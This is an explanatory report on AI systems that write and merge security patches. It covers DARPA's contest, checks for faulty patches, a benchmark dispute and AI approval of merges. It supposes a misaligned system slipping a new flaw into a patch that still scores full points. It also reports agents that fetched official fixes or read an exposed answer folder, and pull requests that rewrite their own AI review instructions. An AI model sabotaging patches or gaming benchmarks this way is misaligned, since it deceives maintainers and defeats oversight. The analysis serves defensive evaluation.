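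The teams had to change their systems for this work because a contest server accepts raw data, but a maintainer needs a readable report. Operators of critical infrastructure were slower to take part. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, said the company had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some thought their own security staff were sufficient, and others were interested but could not get permission. Trail of Bits had more success with medical devices, through a partnership with the US health department.

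DARPA also required the finalists to release their systems as open source, and four did so on the day of the results. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's report on its system, describes this requirement as one difference from DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, which used simplified programs made for the contest. Anyone can now run a finalist's system, though most were built for large cloud clusters, which Zhang and colleagues consider a barrier for small teams. Trail of Bits (2025) offers a version of its system, Buttercup, that runs on a laptop.

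### Where the contest stopped

The organisers tested each patch separately against the original challenge. They never merged two patches from the same system, so a system would not have lost points if its patches conflicted or broke something together. Project maintainers did not decide whether to accept the patches into their code. No system released or installed a new version, and none had to undo a patch that went wrong on a running machine.

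The contest included almost no hostile inputs. The closest equivalent was a set of 13 warnings about possible flaws, five of them false. 42-b3yond-6ug judged 10 correctly and Shellphish 9, while Team Atlanta accepted two of the false ones. A false warning can waste a system's time, but it is not designed to take control of the system, as a prompt injection is. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests could let systems attack one another's patches.

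DARPA banned malicious patches, tampering with the contest's servers and evading the network limits, and enforced these bans with audits and the threat of disqualification. That threat deters the people who build a system, but it would not obviously deter a system with goals that differ from theirs. The automatic checks would not have exposed such a system either, because they ran proofs only for flaws that someone had already found. A patch that removed the planted flaw but quietly introduced another could earn full points unless a reviewer spotted the new flaw in the code.

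## Checking whether an AI-written patch is correct

Many patches for the contest's flaws passed every automatic check, but experts rejected them, so an operator needs to know which faults each check can detect. The checks range from compiling the program, which takes almost no effort, to having an expert read the patch, which takes the most.

The libpng flaw shows how a wrong patch can get through. In simplified form, with `width` and `stride` as signed numbers of bytes, the faulty code was:

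```c
for (y = 0; y < height; y++) {
    unpack(row);                /* row holds width bytes */
    memcpy(out, row, stride);   /* copies too much if rows are padded */
    out += stride;              /* moves to where the next row starts */
}
```

Suppose that a patching system adds one line above the loop:

```c
if (stride > width) stride = width;   /* plausible but wrong */
```

The copy now stays inside the buffer when a program pads its rows. But the loop also uses the stride to find where the next row starts, so the rows of a padded image land too close together and the picture is skewed. The new line also doesn't change negative strides, so programs that store their rows from the bottom up still crash.

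### Automatic checks

The cheapest check is to build the program. This catches misspelt names and mismatched types, and the one-line patch passes.

Next, the system reruns the proof of vulnerability, which catches patches that miss the flaw altogether. But a proof follows only one path to the flaw. The one-line patch passes again because the libpng proof used a padded stride. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in mruby, a small interpreter for the Ruby language. When a call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into an array. A wrong constant made it skip this step in one situation, and the part of mruby that runs the program then read an ordinary value as an array. The developers corrected the constant. An AI agent instead added a type check to the routine that crashed, so other routines could still crash because of the same mistake. If the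 first argument happened to be an array, the check let the call through, and mruby silently used the wrong arguments.

Agents often patch the place where the program crashed. In 92 tasks from an older benchmark, the developers had fixed a function that did not appear in the crash report. In 64% of those tasks, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the crash by editing a function that did appear in the report.

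A project's existing tests catch patches that break behaviour the developers thought to test, but they can miss other errors. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from PHP. The `range()` function, which lists the values between two endpoints, crashed when it received a decimal number and an array because it mistook them for strings. One possible patch throws an error at that point unless both endpoints are strings. It stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests, but it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP should accept by reading `'0'` as a number. The maintainers added a test for that call along with their own fix. Such tests are useful for measuring patching systems on old flaws, but nobody has written them yet when a system patches a new one.

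Fuzzing takes minutes or hours of computing and searches for other inputs that trigger the flaw. For each of their 213 tasks, Shen and colleagues fuzzed the unpatched program in two ten-minute runs, collected the inputs that caused the same crash, and tried them all on each patch. One run started from the original proof and explored nearby paths, finding a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw. The other searched more widely and found a median of 4. Patches from Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the supplied proof in 97.2% of tasks but stopped every variant in only 81.7%. In the libpng example, a fuzzer that varied the stride would probably soon try a negative one and crash the program. It would miss the skewed image, because it detects only crashes and illegal memory use.

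A system can catch changes like that by running the old and new versions on the same harmless inputs and comparing the outputs. Meta's AutoPatchBench (2025) used fuzzing and also compared the internal state of functions. Shen and colleagues warn that comparing internal state can reject good patches, since two programs may behave identically but take different steps. They compare final outputs instead. Without this check, the share of tasks that agents appeared to solve rose by 8.1 percentage points on average. They read all 18 Codex patches that failed only this check and found that all were wrong.

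Comparing the patched program with the old one can also miss errors. In the simplified libpng loop, every padded image triggers the over-read in the old version, so a comparison limited to harmless inputs excludes those images and misses the skew. A correct patch may also need to change some behaviour, as in mruby, where the old program gave wrong answers. Shen and colleagues solved that problem by comparing each patch with a fix they had checked by hand. An operator patching a new flaw has no such fix and can compare only with the faulty version, so someone still has to judge whether a difference is an error.

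### Models as judges

A second AI model can read a patch and reason about inputs that nobody has run. It might notice that the libpng loop uses the stride twice, for example. *EviRepair* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to a separate agent. This reviewer is given the diagnosis, the code changes and the test results, but not the patch writer's reasoning, so it is less likely to repeat a mistaken argument. It can reject a patch that fails to remove the cause even when every test passes. On 230 tasks graded with hidden tests, the system solved 79% on average across three open-weight models, compared with 72% for an ordinary coding agent using the same models. That gain comes from the whole design, which also includes agents that diagnose the flaw before the patch is written.

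A model checking a patch may still miss the same faults as the model that wrote it. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet for the password-manager company 1Password, used models to judge thousands of patches. It tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws in Chrome, the Linux kernel, the mail server Exim, the message broker ActiveMQ, the Spring AI library and Google's Gemini CLI. Every official fix involved several files, functions or code paths. The flaws became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026, so the models had probably not seen the fixes in training.

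The researchers used three ways of working: a single attempt, repeated attempts with a validator, and free exploration. They combined these with nine prompts per flaw, some of which contained wrong information about the cause or the fix. Each combination ran 20 times, giving 540 patches per model for each flaw and 6,480 in total. They discarded 400 attempts in which the model had looked for the official fix. Both models then graded each of the remaining 6,080 patches, and the researchers averaged the grades. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), published on 6 August and revised on 26 October, gives the results:

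| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Removed the flaw and left other behaviour unchanged | 26.0% |
| Removed the flaw but changed unrelated behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers expected more than 67% of the patches to be fully correct, but the share was 31% with vetted, correct guidance and 15% with wrong guidance. More than a third of the patches that removed the flaw were fragile. For Spring AI, both models often escaped certain characters in the user's input instead of replacing the component that could run that input as code, which was the correct fix. An attacker might find a character that the patch doesn't escape.

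The model judges' grades were unreliable. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) takes figures from the later pages of the paper, where the authors compared the models' grades with their own reading and found that they matched only 65.9% of the time. In the Linux kernel, 248 of 783 patches contained the same off-by-one error, and the judges caught 24 of them. Their answer key was the kernel maintainers' first fix, which contained the same error. The maintainers corrected it in the next change. For Chrome, about 40% of the patches with the right overall design moved the flaw to another part of the code instead of removing it, and the judges passed many of them. The charge of disinformation seems excessive, given that the authors published these grading problems themselves. But the judges passed too many patches in both cases, so the true share of correct patches for these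 two flaws was lower than the grades indicate.

### The dispute over the 26%

On 15 September 2026 Trail of Bits published a rebuttal called *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. Wheeler summarises its objections in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation: some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix, others forbade them to run tests, and the researchers used only the default reasoning settings when higher ones were available. After excluding patches that appeared to use the official fix, Trail of Bits found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit. Wheeler adds that Trail of Bits itself calls this figure far too generous as a measure of repair.

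Trail of Bits had an interest in the outcome because it runs Patch the Planet with OpenAI, which made one of the two models, and the 1Password paper criticises two patches from that programme. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, points out that all of the paper's authors had previously worked at Trail of Bits, as Hussain had. Hussain criticises the research itself, complaining that its authors claimed there was very little earlier work and did not cite Meta's benchmark, and that their "peer review" consisted of comments from three people in the industry.

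1Password kept its main figures when it revised its account in October. The new title limits the subject to complex, novel vulnerabilities and puts the quality of the information first. 1Password says it chose default settings, cost limits and guidance that was sometimes wrong because developers plausibly work under those conditions. It accepts that these conditions may have limited what the tools could achieve, and suggests testing whether stronger verification improves the results. It has also released all 6,480 patches so others can regrade them.

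The 86% and the 26.0% are compatible because they measure different things. Trail of Bits counted patches that blocked the supplied exploit when it was rerun, in a set about half the size of 1Password's. 1Password counted patches that its model judges considered completely correct, including those written from wrong instructions. If 86% of the full set blocked the exploit and the judges were right, about 40% of all patches blocked it but left another route open or added a new flaw. PatchBench found a similar gap, with Codex stopping 97.2% of the supplied crashes but solving only 59.2% of the tasks.

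Neither figure measures how often a well-run patching system would succeed. The misleading prompts and default settings lowered the 26.0%, while the lenient judges raised it, and nobody has measured which effect was larger. The 31% that 1Password reports for correct guidance better fits a system that has already confirmed the cause of a flaw. That figure is also uncertain, because flyingpenguin quotes 65.0% from the original paper, though the two may count different prompts or outcomes. None of these figures applies to routine updates like those in Atlassian's pipeline, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult flaws.

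### Benchmarks that count a stopped crash as a repair

Developers of patching systems usually measure them with benchmarks, and some benchmarks accept any patch that stops the supplied crash. Le and colleagues examined the effect of this on 112 historical bugs from 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. They graded three generations of Claude models by the usual checks and by the tests that each project's maintainers had added with their own fix:

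| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the existing tests | Passed the maintainers' added tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash failed the tests that maintainers added. Some may still have been acceptable, because a maintainer's test can pass only one of several reasonable behaviours. The models scored almost the same on the existing tests.

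Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets, three of which, including the widely used SEC-bench, count a patch as correct if it stops a single exploit input. That affects some of the highest published scores. Shi and colleagues report that their system averages 93% on SEC-bench. When Shen and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, it scored 97.3% on SEC-bench but only 59.2% on PatchBench.

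Agents can also score well by finding an existing fix. Le and colleagues describe one agent that fetched the official fix from the web within its first four steps. Another found an earlier, almost identical fix in the project's history, which a human developer might also have looked up. A third read the correct patch from a folder that the researchers had left accessible by mistake. Even without access to the fix, a model may reproduce it from its training data. Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of agents' patches on SEC-bench closely resembled the developers' published ones. For PatchBench, they moved old flaws into newer versions of the same projects and altered the surrounding code, and the share of close matches fell to almost zero.

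Other faults lower scores. In one case, an agent wrote a correct fix and its own test, but its test changed the same file as the maintainers' test, so the benchmark could not add the maintainers' test and recorded a failure. Such collisions occurred in up to 32% of cases in a full run. Instructions also affect scores. When the agent was told how to build and test C and C++ projects, the share of crashes it stopped rose from 72% to 92%, but the share of patches that passed the maintainers' added tests rose only from 28% to 36%. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, suggests that buyers ask vendors which tests their score includes, whether the agent had internet access or the project's history, and what it knew about building the code.

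Newer models do better on stricter tests as well. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeats the earlier experiment on the contest's 63 flaws. The best tools of early 2026 correctly fixed about 45 of them, against 33 for Claude Code with a 2025 model. About 80% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were correct, up from 62%. In PatchBench, the same agent software solved 42.3% of tasks with GPT-5 and 58.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol, although both models stopped more than 96% of the supplied crashes. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task helped much less, taking Codex from 59.2% to 61.5%. Of the 213 tasks, 67 were not solved by any of the 11 agents.

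### What review costs

An expert can catch what the automatic checks miss, such as a skewed image or a rejected input that should have worked, by finding out what the software is supposed to do. But this takes time. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that confidently judging a patch for a complex flaw often requires at least as much understanding as writing a correct one. A patch attempt cost $2.11 with ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, so a patching system can produce more patches than its reviewers can read.

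A simple model shows when review still saves time. Let *U* be the hours an expert needs to understand the flaw, *w* the further hours needed to write and test a fix, *r* the hours needed to read one proposed patch, and *p* the share of proposed patches that are correct. Writing the fix by hand takes *U* + *w* hours. Reading patches until a correct one turns up takes, on average, *U* + *r*/*p* hours, because the expert reads 1/*p* of them. The understanding is needed either way, so the patching system saves time only if

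*r*/*p* < *w*

If reading a patch takes half an hour and 26% are correct, the expert spends about 1.9 hours reading for each correct patch. Someone who understood the libpng flaw could probably have written its two-line fix faster than that. A fix that requires rewriting several files could take much longer, so the system might save days. For an update to a package version already known to be safe, *U* and *r* are both small, which helps explain why Atlassian's engineers could accept so many of their agent's changes.

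Running the automatic checks first raises *p*, because reviewers then see fewer bad patches. The PatchBench results for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol show by how much. The last column assumes that every correct patch passes all the checks:

| Checks passed | Patches left out of 213 | Wrong patches among them |
|---|---|---|
| The supplied proof | 207 | 90 (43%) |
| The proof and the fuzzed variants | 174 | 57 (33%) |
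| All of these, plus the unit tests and the output comparison | 126 | 9 (7%) |

Shen and colleagues found the nine wrong patches in the last row by reading the patches that passed every check. An expert who reviewed only these patches would read about 1.1 for each correct one, compared with 1.8 if the patches had passed only the supplied proof. The saving would be smaller in practice because the last row depends on a hand-checked fix, which doesn't exist for a new flaw. In comments that 1Password published, Anthropic also recommends judging patches by running them instead of only reading them, and still having experts make the final decision at current model capabilities.

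Experts also write faulty patches. The kernel maintainers' first fix for the Linux flaw contained the off-by-one error that the model judges later missed. The maintainers of freenginx, a web server, rejected a patch from Trail of Bits and wrote their own, which let a client crash the server, according to flyingpenguin. Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and the 1Password study did not test human programmers on the same six flaws, so it is unclear whether the 26.0% is below human performance, or by how much.

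## Deciding who may merge a patch

A patching system can write more patches than experts can read, so its operator has to decide which ones a person must approve before they enter the main code. The patching tools that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell all stop before the merge, which leaves this decision to their customers.

### What the tools may do

According to Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*, the product version of CodeMender, Google DeepMind's patching agent, works through a client program on the user's own machine. The user puts a copy of the code there, and the client builds it, runs tests and tries exploits for an agent on Google's servers. The agent receives the snippets it needs but does not clone the repository. Sandboxing the client's commands is optional.

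Google also runs CodeMender inside OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory flaw in a C or C++ project, CodeMender writes a patch and the service attaches it to the report. Projects can opt out, and Google sends no patches to projects that restrict AI code. Google engineers review each patch first, but only temporarily, during the beta (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*). Once they stop, the maintainers will be the only people checking. Google also had people check every patch in CodeMender's first six months, when projects accepted 72 of its fixes (Popa and Flynn, 2025, *Introducing CodeMender*).

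Codex Security and Claude Security both connect to the customer's repository. Codex Security tries to reproduce each flaw in an isolated environment, then proposes a patch that the user can turn into a pull request. OpenAI's *Codex Security* recommends running a separate AI reviewer on those pull requests, alongside the team's normal review. Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes a tool that can reach only the repository it has been invited into. The tool puts each patch on a branch, and a person decides whether to go further.

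The command-line version of Codex Security has wider access because its local scans run with the user's own operating-system permissions. OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* says that these scans do not pause for approval and advises users to remove unrelated credentials first. If an engineer's machine holds a token that can merge patches, the scan may have access to it. The scan resembles the `cp` command in Miller and Shapiro's example, which needs all of its user's rights to copy one file.

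GitHub offers two kinds of AI fix for code scanning alerts. Copilot Autofix suggests a change for a developer to review and apply. With agentic autofix, an agent explores the code, writes a fix, reruns the scan and opens a draft pull request, typically in two to four minutes, according to GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026). GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning* explains that the rerun uses a standard set of queries, so it cannot confirm a fix for an alert that came from a project's own queries.

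According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, the agent can push only to its own branches, and the developer who requested a change cannot approve it. By default, the project's automatic workflows do not run on the agent's pull requests until a person clicks a button. GitHub advises checking the proposed changes first, because workflows can have access to secrets.

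Dependabot also only proposes changes. In GitHub's sample for automatic merging, a separate workflow holds the write permission.

| Tool | Highest permission | What it produces | Who accepts the change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMender, the product | Read | A tested patch on the user's machine | The user's team | Google Cloud, undated |
| CodeMender in OSS-Fuzz | Read | A patch attached to a report | The maintainers, after a Google engineer's review | Kilian and Ingram, 29 July 2026 |
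| Codex Security | Propose | A patch that can become a pull request | An engineer | OpenAI, undated |
| Claude Security | Propose | A branch ready for a pull request | A person on the team | Anthropic, undated |
| Copilot Autofix | Read | One suggested change | The developer who applies it | GitHub, undated |
| Agentic autofix | Propose | A draft pull request | A reviewer other than the person who asked for it | GitHub, 10 July 2026 |
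| Dependabot with a merge workflow | Merge, held by the workflow | A merged update | A rule, once required checks and reviews pass | GitHub, undated |

### When an AI's approval counts

Since 1 September 2026, an AI can also give the approval that a project's rules require. Copilot's code review normally leaves comments that do not count as approval. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announces a setting, off by default, that makes Copilot's approvals count toward the requirement. Administrators can limit the setting to chosen file paths, and new commits cancel Copilot's earlier approval.

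GitHub's Agent Merge feature has Copilot read a pull request, fix whatever is blocking it and merge it as soon as GitHub's rules allow. Suppose a developer opens a pull request with a patch written by an AI agent, the project requires one approval and accepts Copilot's, and the developer turns on Agent Merge. Together, these settings can let the patch reach the main code without any person having read it, which no single setting allows.

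Copilot's approval is also weakened because a pull request can change the instructions for its own review. GitHub designed Copilot to read a project's review instructions from the branch under review so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. Copilot may also miss problems, especially in large or complex changes, and GitHub's *Application card* advises careful human review in addition to Copilot's. A project that follows this advice for every change gains little from letting Copilot approve.

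### How Anthropic merges its own code

Anthropic gives its internal agents more authority than it gives Claude Security. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* (August 2026), Clinton, the company's deputy security chief, reports that Claude writes about 80% of the code Anthropic merges. An internal version of Claude Tag, one of its agent products, merges more than half of all code.

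That does not mean that more than half goes in without human approval, because an agent can carry out a merge that a person has approved. Clinton writes that engineers own final approval, but also that Anthropic reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code. Some changes therefore seem to go in without a person reading them first, and Clinton does not give their share. The process has five stages:

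1. *Writing.* Claude follows security guidelines stored with the code and checks its own work for flaws as it writes.
2. *Review.* Several agents examine each pull request. Each has a narrow focus and can look up past incidents. Conventional scanning tools add their own findings.
3. *Approval.* Anthropic sorts its code by risk and decides which parts to automate. Some entire codebases require strict human approval.
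4. *Logging.* A central security log records each automatic approval with the signals and reasoning behind it.
5. *Audit.* People review a sample of the approved changes, weighted towards the riskier ones.

A new AI reviewer at Anthropic begins in *shadow mode*, posting comments while a person still approves changes. Staff also try to slip malicious changes past it. The company separates duties, so the agent that investigates production failures cannot deploy a fix.

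Anthropic also requires its review agents to prove that each finding is valid. As its confidence in them grew, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The company estimates that its current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had already got past earlier reviews and were probably harder to catch than average.

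Clinton argues that narrow agents do not share blind spots, so one can catch what another misses. The benefit depends on how independent their mistakes are. If three reviewers each miss 30% of faults, 2.7% get past all three when their misses are independent, and 30% do when they all miss the same faults. Reviewers built on the same model probably fall somewhere in between. In the 1Password study, one faulty answer key misled both model judges, although they came from different companies.

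Clinton's account omits the figures that would show how safe the process is, such as how many automatically approved changes turned out to be faulty. Anthropic also sells the models that do the reviewing.

### Two companies that let AI approve

*AI is approving our pull requests*, from the customer-service software company Intercom, reports that just over 19% of changes across the company's two main codebases had no approval from a human reviewer. Intercom's system divides the review among agents, which check, for example, whether the code does what its description promises. The system refuses to approve large changes, and any engineer can ask for a human review. The engineer who ships a change must watch it in production and be ready to undo it. Changes reach production an average of 12 minutes after they are merged.

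Intercom reverted none of the more than 100 pull requests that AI approved in a pilot. This is weak evidence that AI approval is safe, because a pilot of 100 would have no reverts about 59% of the time even if the true rate were 0.53%. Intercom reports that rate for backend code written by AI, against 5.39% for backend code written by people. But these rates compare who wrote the changes, not who approved them. Agents take part in more than 93% of Intercom's pull requests, so the few that people still write alone may be unusually difficult.

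Customer.io, which sells marketing software, reports no production incidents after 500 AI approvals. Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that the time to merge fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. That saves about three hours, far less than the 72-hour review in the earlier example. If the chance of attack is one in a thousand per hour, waiting three hours less prevents an attack in 0.3% of cases. At companies whose reviewers respond this quickly, saving reviewers' time is a better reason to merge automatically.

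### Twice the pull requests, less reading

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how much reviewers can absorb when output rises. The study followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling output within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company is anonymous, and its figures may overlap with Intercom's, so the two accounts should not count as independent evidence.

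The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled, and the company made up the difference mainly with AI review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |

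About half of all pull requests received a human approval with no comment, before and after. The reviewers may have read the code carefully, but an approval without comment leaves no evidence that they did.

Reviewers elsewhere are also commenting less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Some of those other changes probably involved AI too, since the study relied on visible traces of it.

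Intercom argues that reviewers with too much to read start approving patches without reading them, and that an AI reviewer is better than a person who does this. These figures support the first claim. A rule that requires human approval does not guarantee that a person has understood the patch. Whether an AI reviewer does better depends on how many faults each misses, and none of these companies has published that comparison.

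### What revert rates miss

The company in the study saw no rise in the share of pull requests that revert an earlier one. He et al. read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that the revert rate does not capture defects, incidents or maintenance problems. Several of these gaps matter especially for security patches.

A team reverts a change only after someone notices a problem and traces it to that change. A patch that stops one crash but leaves the flaw reachable by another route causes no new problem for anyone to notice. Most of the wrong patches Codex wrote for PatchBench did this, and few would have prompted a revert.

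The libpng flaw would not have shown up in a revert count either, because the maintainers fixed it with two new lines instead of undoing the faulty change. He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes in the 7 and 14 days after a merge and found no sign of extra repairs following AI-written changes. The libpng fix came after 51 days, outside both windows.

The number of reverts can also grow while the share of pull requests reverted stays stable or falls. Reverts per developer rose 1.4 times while pull requests rose 1.8 times, so the share fell. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, but He and colleagues could not tell whether those fixes repaired old defects or new ones that AI had introduced.

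Companies choose the safer changes for an AI to approve, so a low revert rate among small, routine changes does not predict the rate for security patches to complicated code. To learn how many faulty patches get in, an operator has to audit a random sample or plant faults and count how many the reviewers catch.

### The arithmetic of merging and auditing

Suppose a company's patching system produces 200 patches a day and each takes 30 minutes to review. Reviewing them all takes 100 hours, a full working day for more than 12 people. If the company merges 60% of them automatically, reviewing the remaining 80 takes 40 hours.

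If 5% of the 120 automatically merged patches are faulty, 6 faults enter the main code each day. If people audit 10% of those patches after the merge, they read 12, of which 0.6 are faulty on average. If they catch 70% of the faults they read, they find 0.42 a day. The audit takes another 6 hours and leaves more than 5.5 of the 6 faults in the code.

Full review lets faults through as well. The table assumes that 5% of all patches are faulty and that the auditors always catch 70%, but it varies how many faults the ordinary reviewers catch:

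| Arrangement | Reviewer hours a day | Faults left if reviewers catch 70% | Faults left if reviewers catch 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review all 200 | 100 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| 120 merge automatically, no audit | 40 | 7.2 | 9.2 |
| 120 merge automatically, 10% audit | 46 | 6.8 | 8.8 |

Automatic merge with an audit saves 54 hours a day. If reviewers are careful, it more than doubles the faults left in the code. If they mostly click approve, it adds about 10% more faults. The case for automatic merge is therefore strongest where human review is already weak. But a company with weak review could also use some of the saved hours to have people read the remaining 80 patches properly. If that raised their catch rate from 20% to 70%, the company would end up with 6.8 faults a day instead of 8.0, while using fewer than half the original hours.

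The 5% is also optimistic for difficult flaws. In Team Atlanta's 2026 test, about 20% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong. At that rate, automatic merge would let in 24 faults a day, and the audit would find fewer than 2 of them.

A 10% audit is more useful for detecting a rise in the fault rate than for catching individual faults. Over 20 working days, auditors would find an average of 8.4 faults if the fault rate stayed at 5%, and 16.8 if it doubled. If the company treats 14 or more faults as a warning, it will get a false alarm in about 5% of such periods and detect a doubling in about 79% of them. At the doubled rate, the company will have merged 240 faulty patches by the end of the 20 days. A 50% audit would provide the same evidence in 4 days, but would take 30 hours of reading a day instead of 6. A company could therefore audit heavily when it first grants permission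 and reduce the audits once it knows the fault rate.

### Setting the rules

Which code needs a human approver depends on how much damage a fault could do and how fast the operator could undo it. GitHub's rules can enforce such distinctions by file path. *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (GitHub, 2026) gives the example of requiring two reviews from the security team for any change to login code. Some files that never run in the product, such as tests, release workflows and the instructions that AI reviewers read, should also need human approval, because a patch that changes them can weaken the checks on every later patch.

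It is safer to decide which patches can merge automatically by the strength of the evidence that they are correct than by their size. Small changes are easier to read and undo, but the wrong libpng patch in the earlier example was a single line. An update to a package version that many others already use comes with much more evidence than a fix for a newly found flaw, so an operator could let such updates merge automatically and require human review before merging new fixes. If a flaw in an online service is under active attack, the operator may be justified in merging the fix first and having a person review it straight afterwards, as long as the operator can reverse the change within minutes.

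The system that wrote a patch should not approve it, and the operator should test the approver before relying on it. The operator can measure the approver's catch rate directly by planting faults, but a small trial gives only a rough estimate. If the approver catches 35 of 50 planted faults, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. The result also holds only for the version tested, so a new model needs a new trial.

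Some open-source projects take a similar approach but leave the merge to a person. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes one of them, Vercel's programming toolkit AI SDK, where separate agents reproduce a bug, write a fix and review it. Four weeks after Vercel introduced the system, its agents were writing 25–35% of the project's merged pull requests. Lars Grammel, an engineer at Vercel, says the team comes to trust an agent configuration based on its record with a category of bug. An operator could grant merge permission on the same basis, for one configuration and one category of bug at a time.

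Withdrawing the permission is easier if the operator has decided beforehand what would trigger it. Triggers include an audit count above the limit, a serious flaw traced to an automatic merge, a change of model, or a month without audits. The power to withdraw belongs to people with the administer permission, which the patching system must not have.

The operator also needs enough reviewers to manage without automatic merge. In the example, a company that has cut its review time to 46 hours a day would need 100 if it withdrew automatic merge from all patches at once. About 108 patches a day would pile up, each leaving a flaw open, and managers would be under pressure to restore automatic merge. Withdrawing it from one class of patch at a time would keep the backlog smaller.

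## Releasing and installing patches on running systems

A faulty patch merged into the main code does no harm until a machine runs it, and before then a maintainer can undo the merge with one command. Once the patch is installed, someone has to remove or replace it on every machine, and it may already have stopped a service or destroyed data. Permission to release and deploy patches therefore needs stricter limits than permission to merge them.

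### The credentials behind each permission

To release a version, a project needs a token for the service that distributes it, such as the npm registry for JavaScript packages. Many publishers also sign each file with a secret key, and users' machines reject any file whose signature does not match. A machine that trusts the key accepts any file signed with it, including a bad patch. Installed programs look for new versions on an update channel, and whoever controls the channel chooses which version they get.

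Deploying a patch requires a production credential, such as a cloud role that can stop, replace and start programs on live machines. Such a role often also gives access to the service's data.

| Credential | Permission | What it allows | How to undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to merge | Merge | Changing the main code | Revert the change |
| Registry token | Release | Publishing under the project's name | Publish a replacement; old copies stay in use until users update |
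| Signing key | Release | Making machines accept a file as genuine | Replace the file; if the key leaked, make every machine stop trusting it |
| Control of an update channel | Release, and in effect deploy if machines update automatically | Choosing the version that machines fetch | Offer a repaired version; a machine that cannot start cannot fetch it |
| Production credential | Deploy | Replacing or stopping live programs, and often deleting data | Reinstall the old version and restore the data from a backup |

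Reinstalling the old version brings back the flaw that the patch removed. Sometimes the old version no longer works, because the new one has converted the stored data to a different format.

### Machines that replaced their own services

DARPA tested automatic replacement of live services long before language models could write patches. In the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge on 4 August 2016, seven machines each defended their own copies of the same network services and attacked their rivals' copies, without human help. DARPA (2016) called it the first all-machine hacking tournament. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, describe the scoring, which they designed. In each of 96 rounds, a machine's score for a service was

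availability × security × attack

The availability score ran from 0 to 1 and fell if the service failed functional tests, ran more than 5% slower or used over 5% more memory. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the service that round and 1 if one did. Attack ran from 1 to 2, depending on how many of the six rivals the machine broke into. A machine that replaced a service got zero for availability for one round, and so scored zero for that service. The organisers wanted this rule to imitate the harm downtime causes.

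This meant that a machine lost many points by patching in advance. Leaving out the attack points, a working service that nobody broke into earned 2 points a round, so a machine lost 2 points by replacing it. A machine that waited for a break-in lost 3 points if one came: 1 in the round of the attack and 2 in the round of the replacement. Patching in advance was therefore better only if the chance of an attack exceeded two thirds. Rivals broke into 20 of the 82 services (24%), so a machine that waited would have lost an average of 0.73 points per service, assuming that it noticed each attack at once and that its patches worked. Price and colleagues also conclude that patching only after an attack would have scored higher.

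Real operators have more reason to patch early than contestants did. A contestant lost half its points for a round after a break-in, but an operator can't undo the theft of its data. An operator with spare machines can also replace its running machines one at a time without interrupting the service.

At least two teams severely slowed their own services with flawed replacements. One team's machine never replaced a service twice, even when feedback showed that the first replacement had failed, because at the last minute the team had removed the code for responding to such feedback. Another machine restored the original program whenever the feedback was poor, so it sometimes removed a replacement that worked perfectly because a different service on the same computer was using up the processor. Automatic rollback needs to identify which change caused a fault, which is harder than detecting the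 fault.

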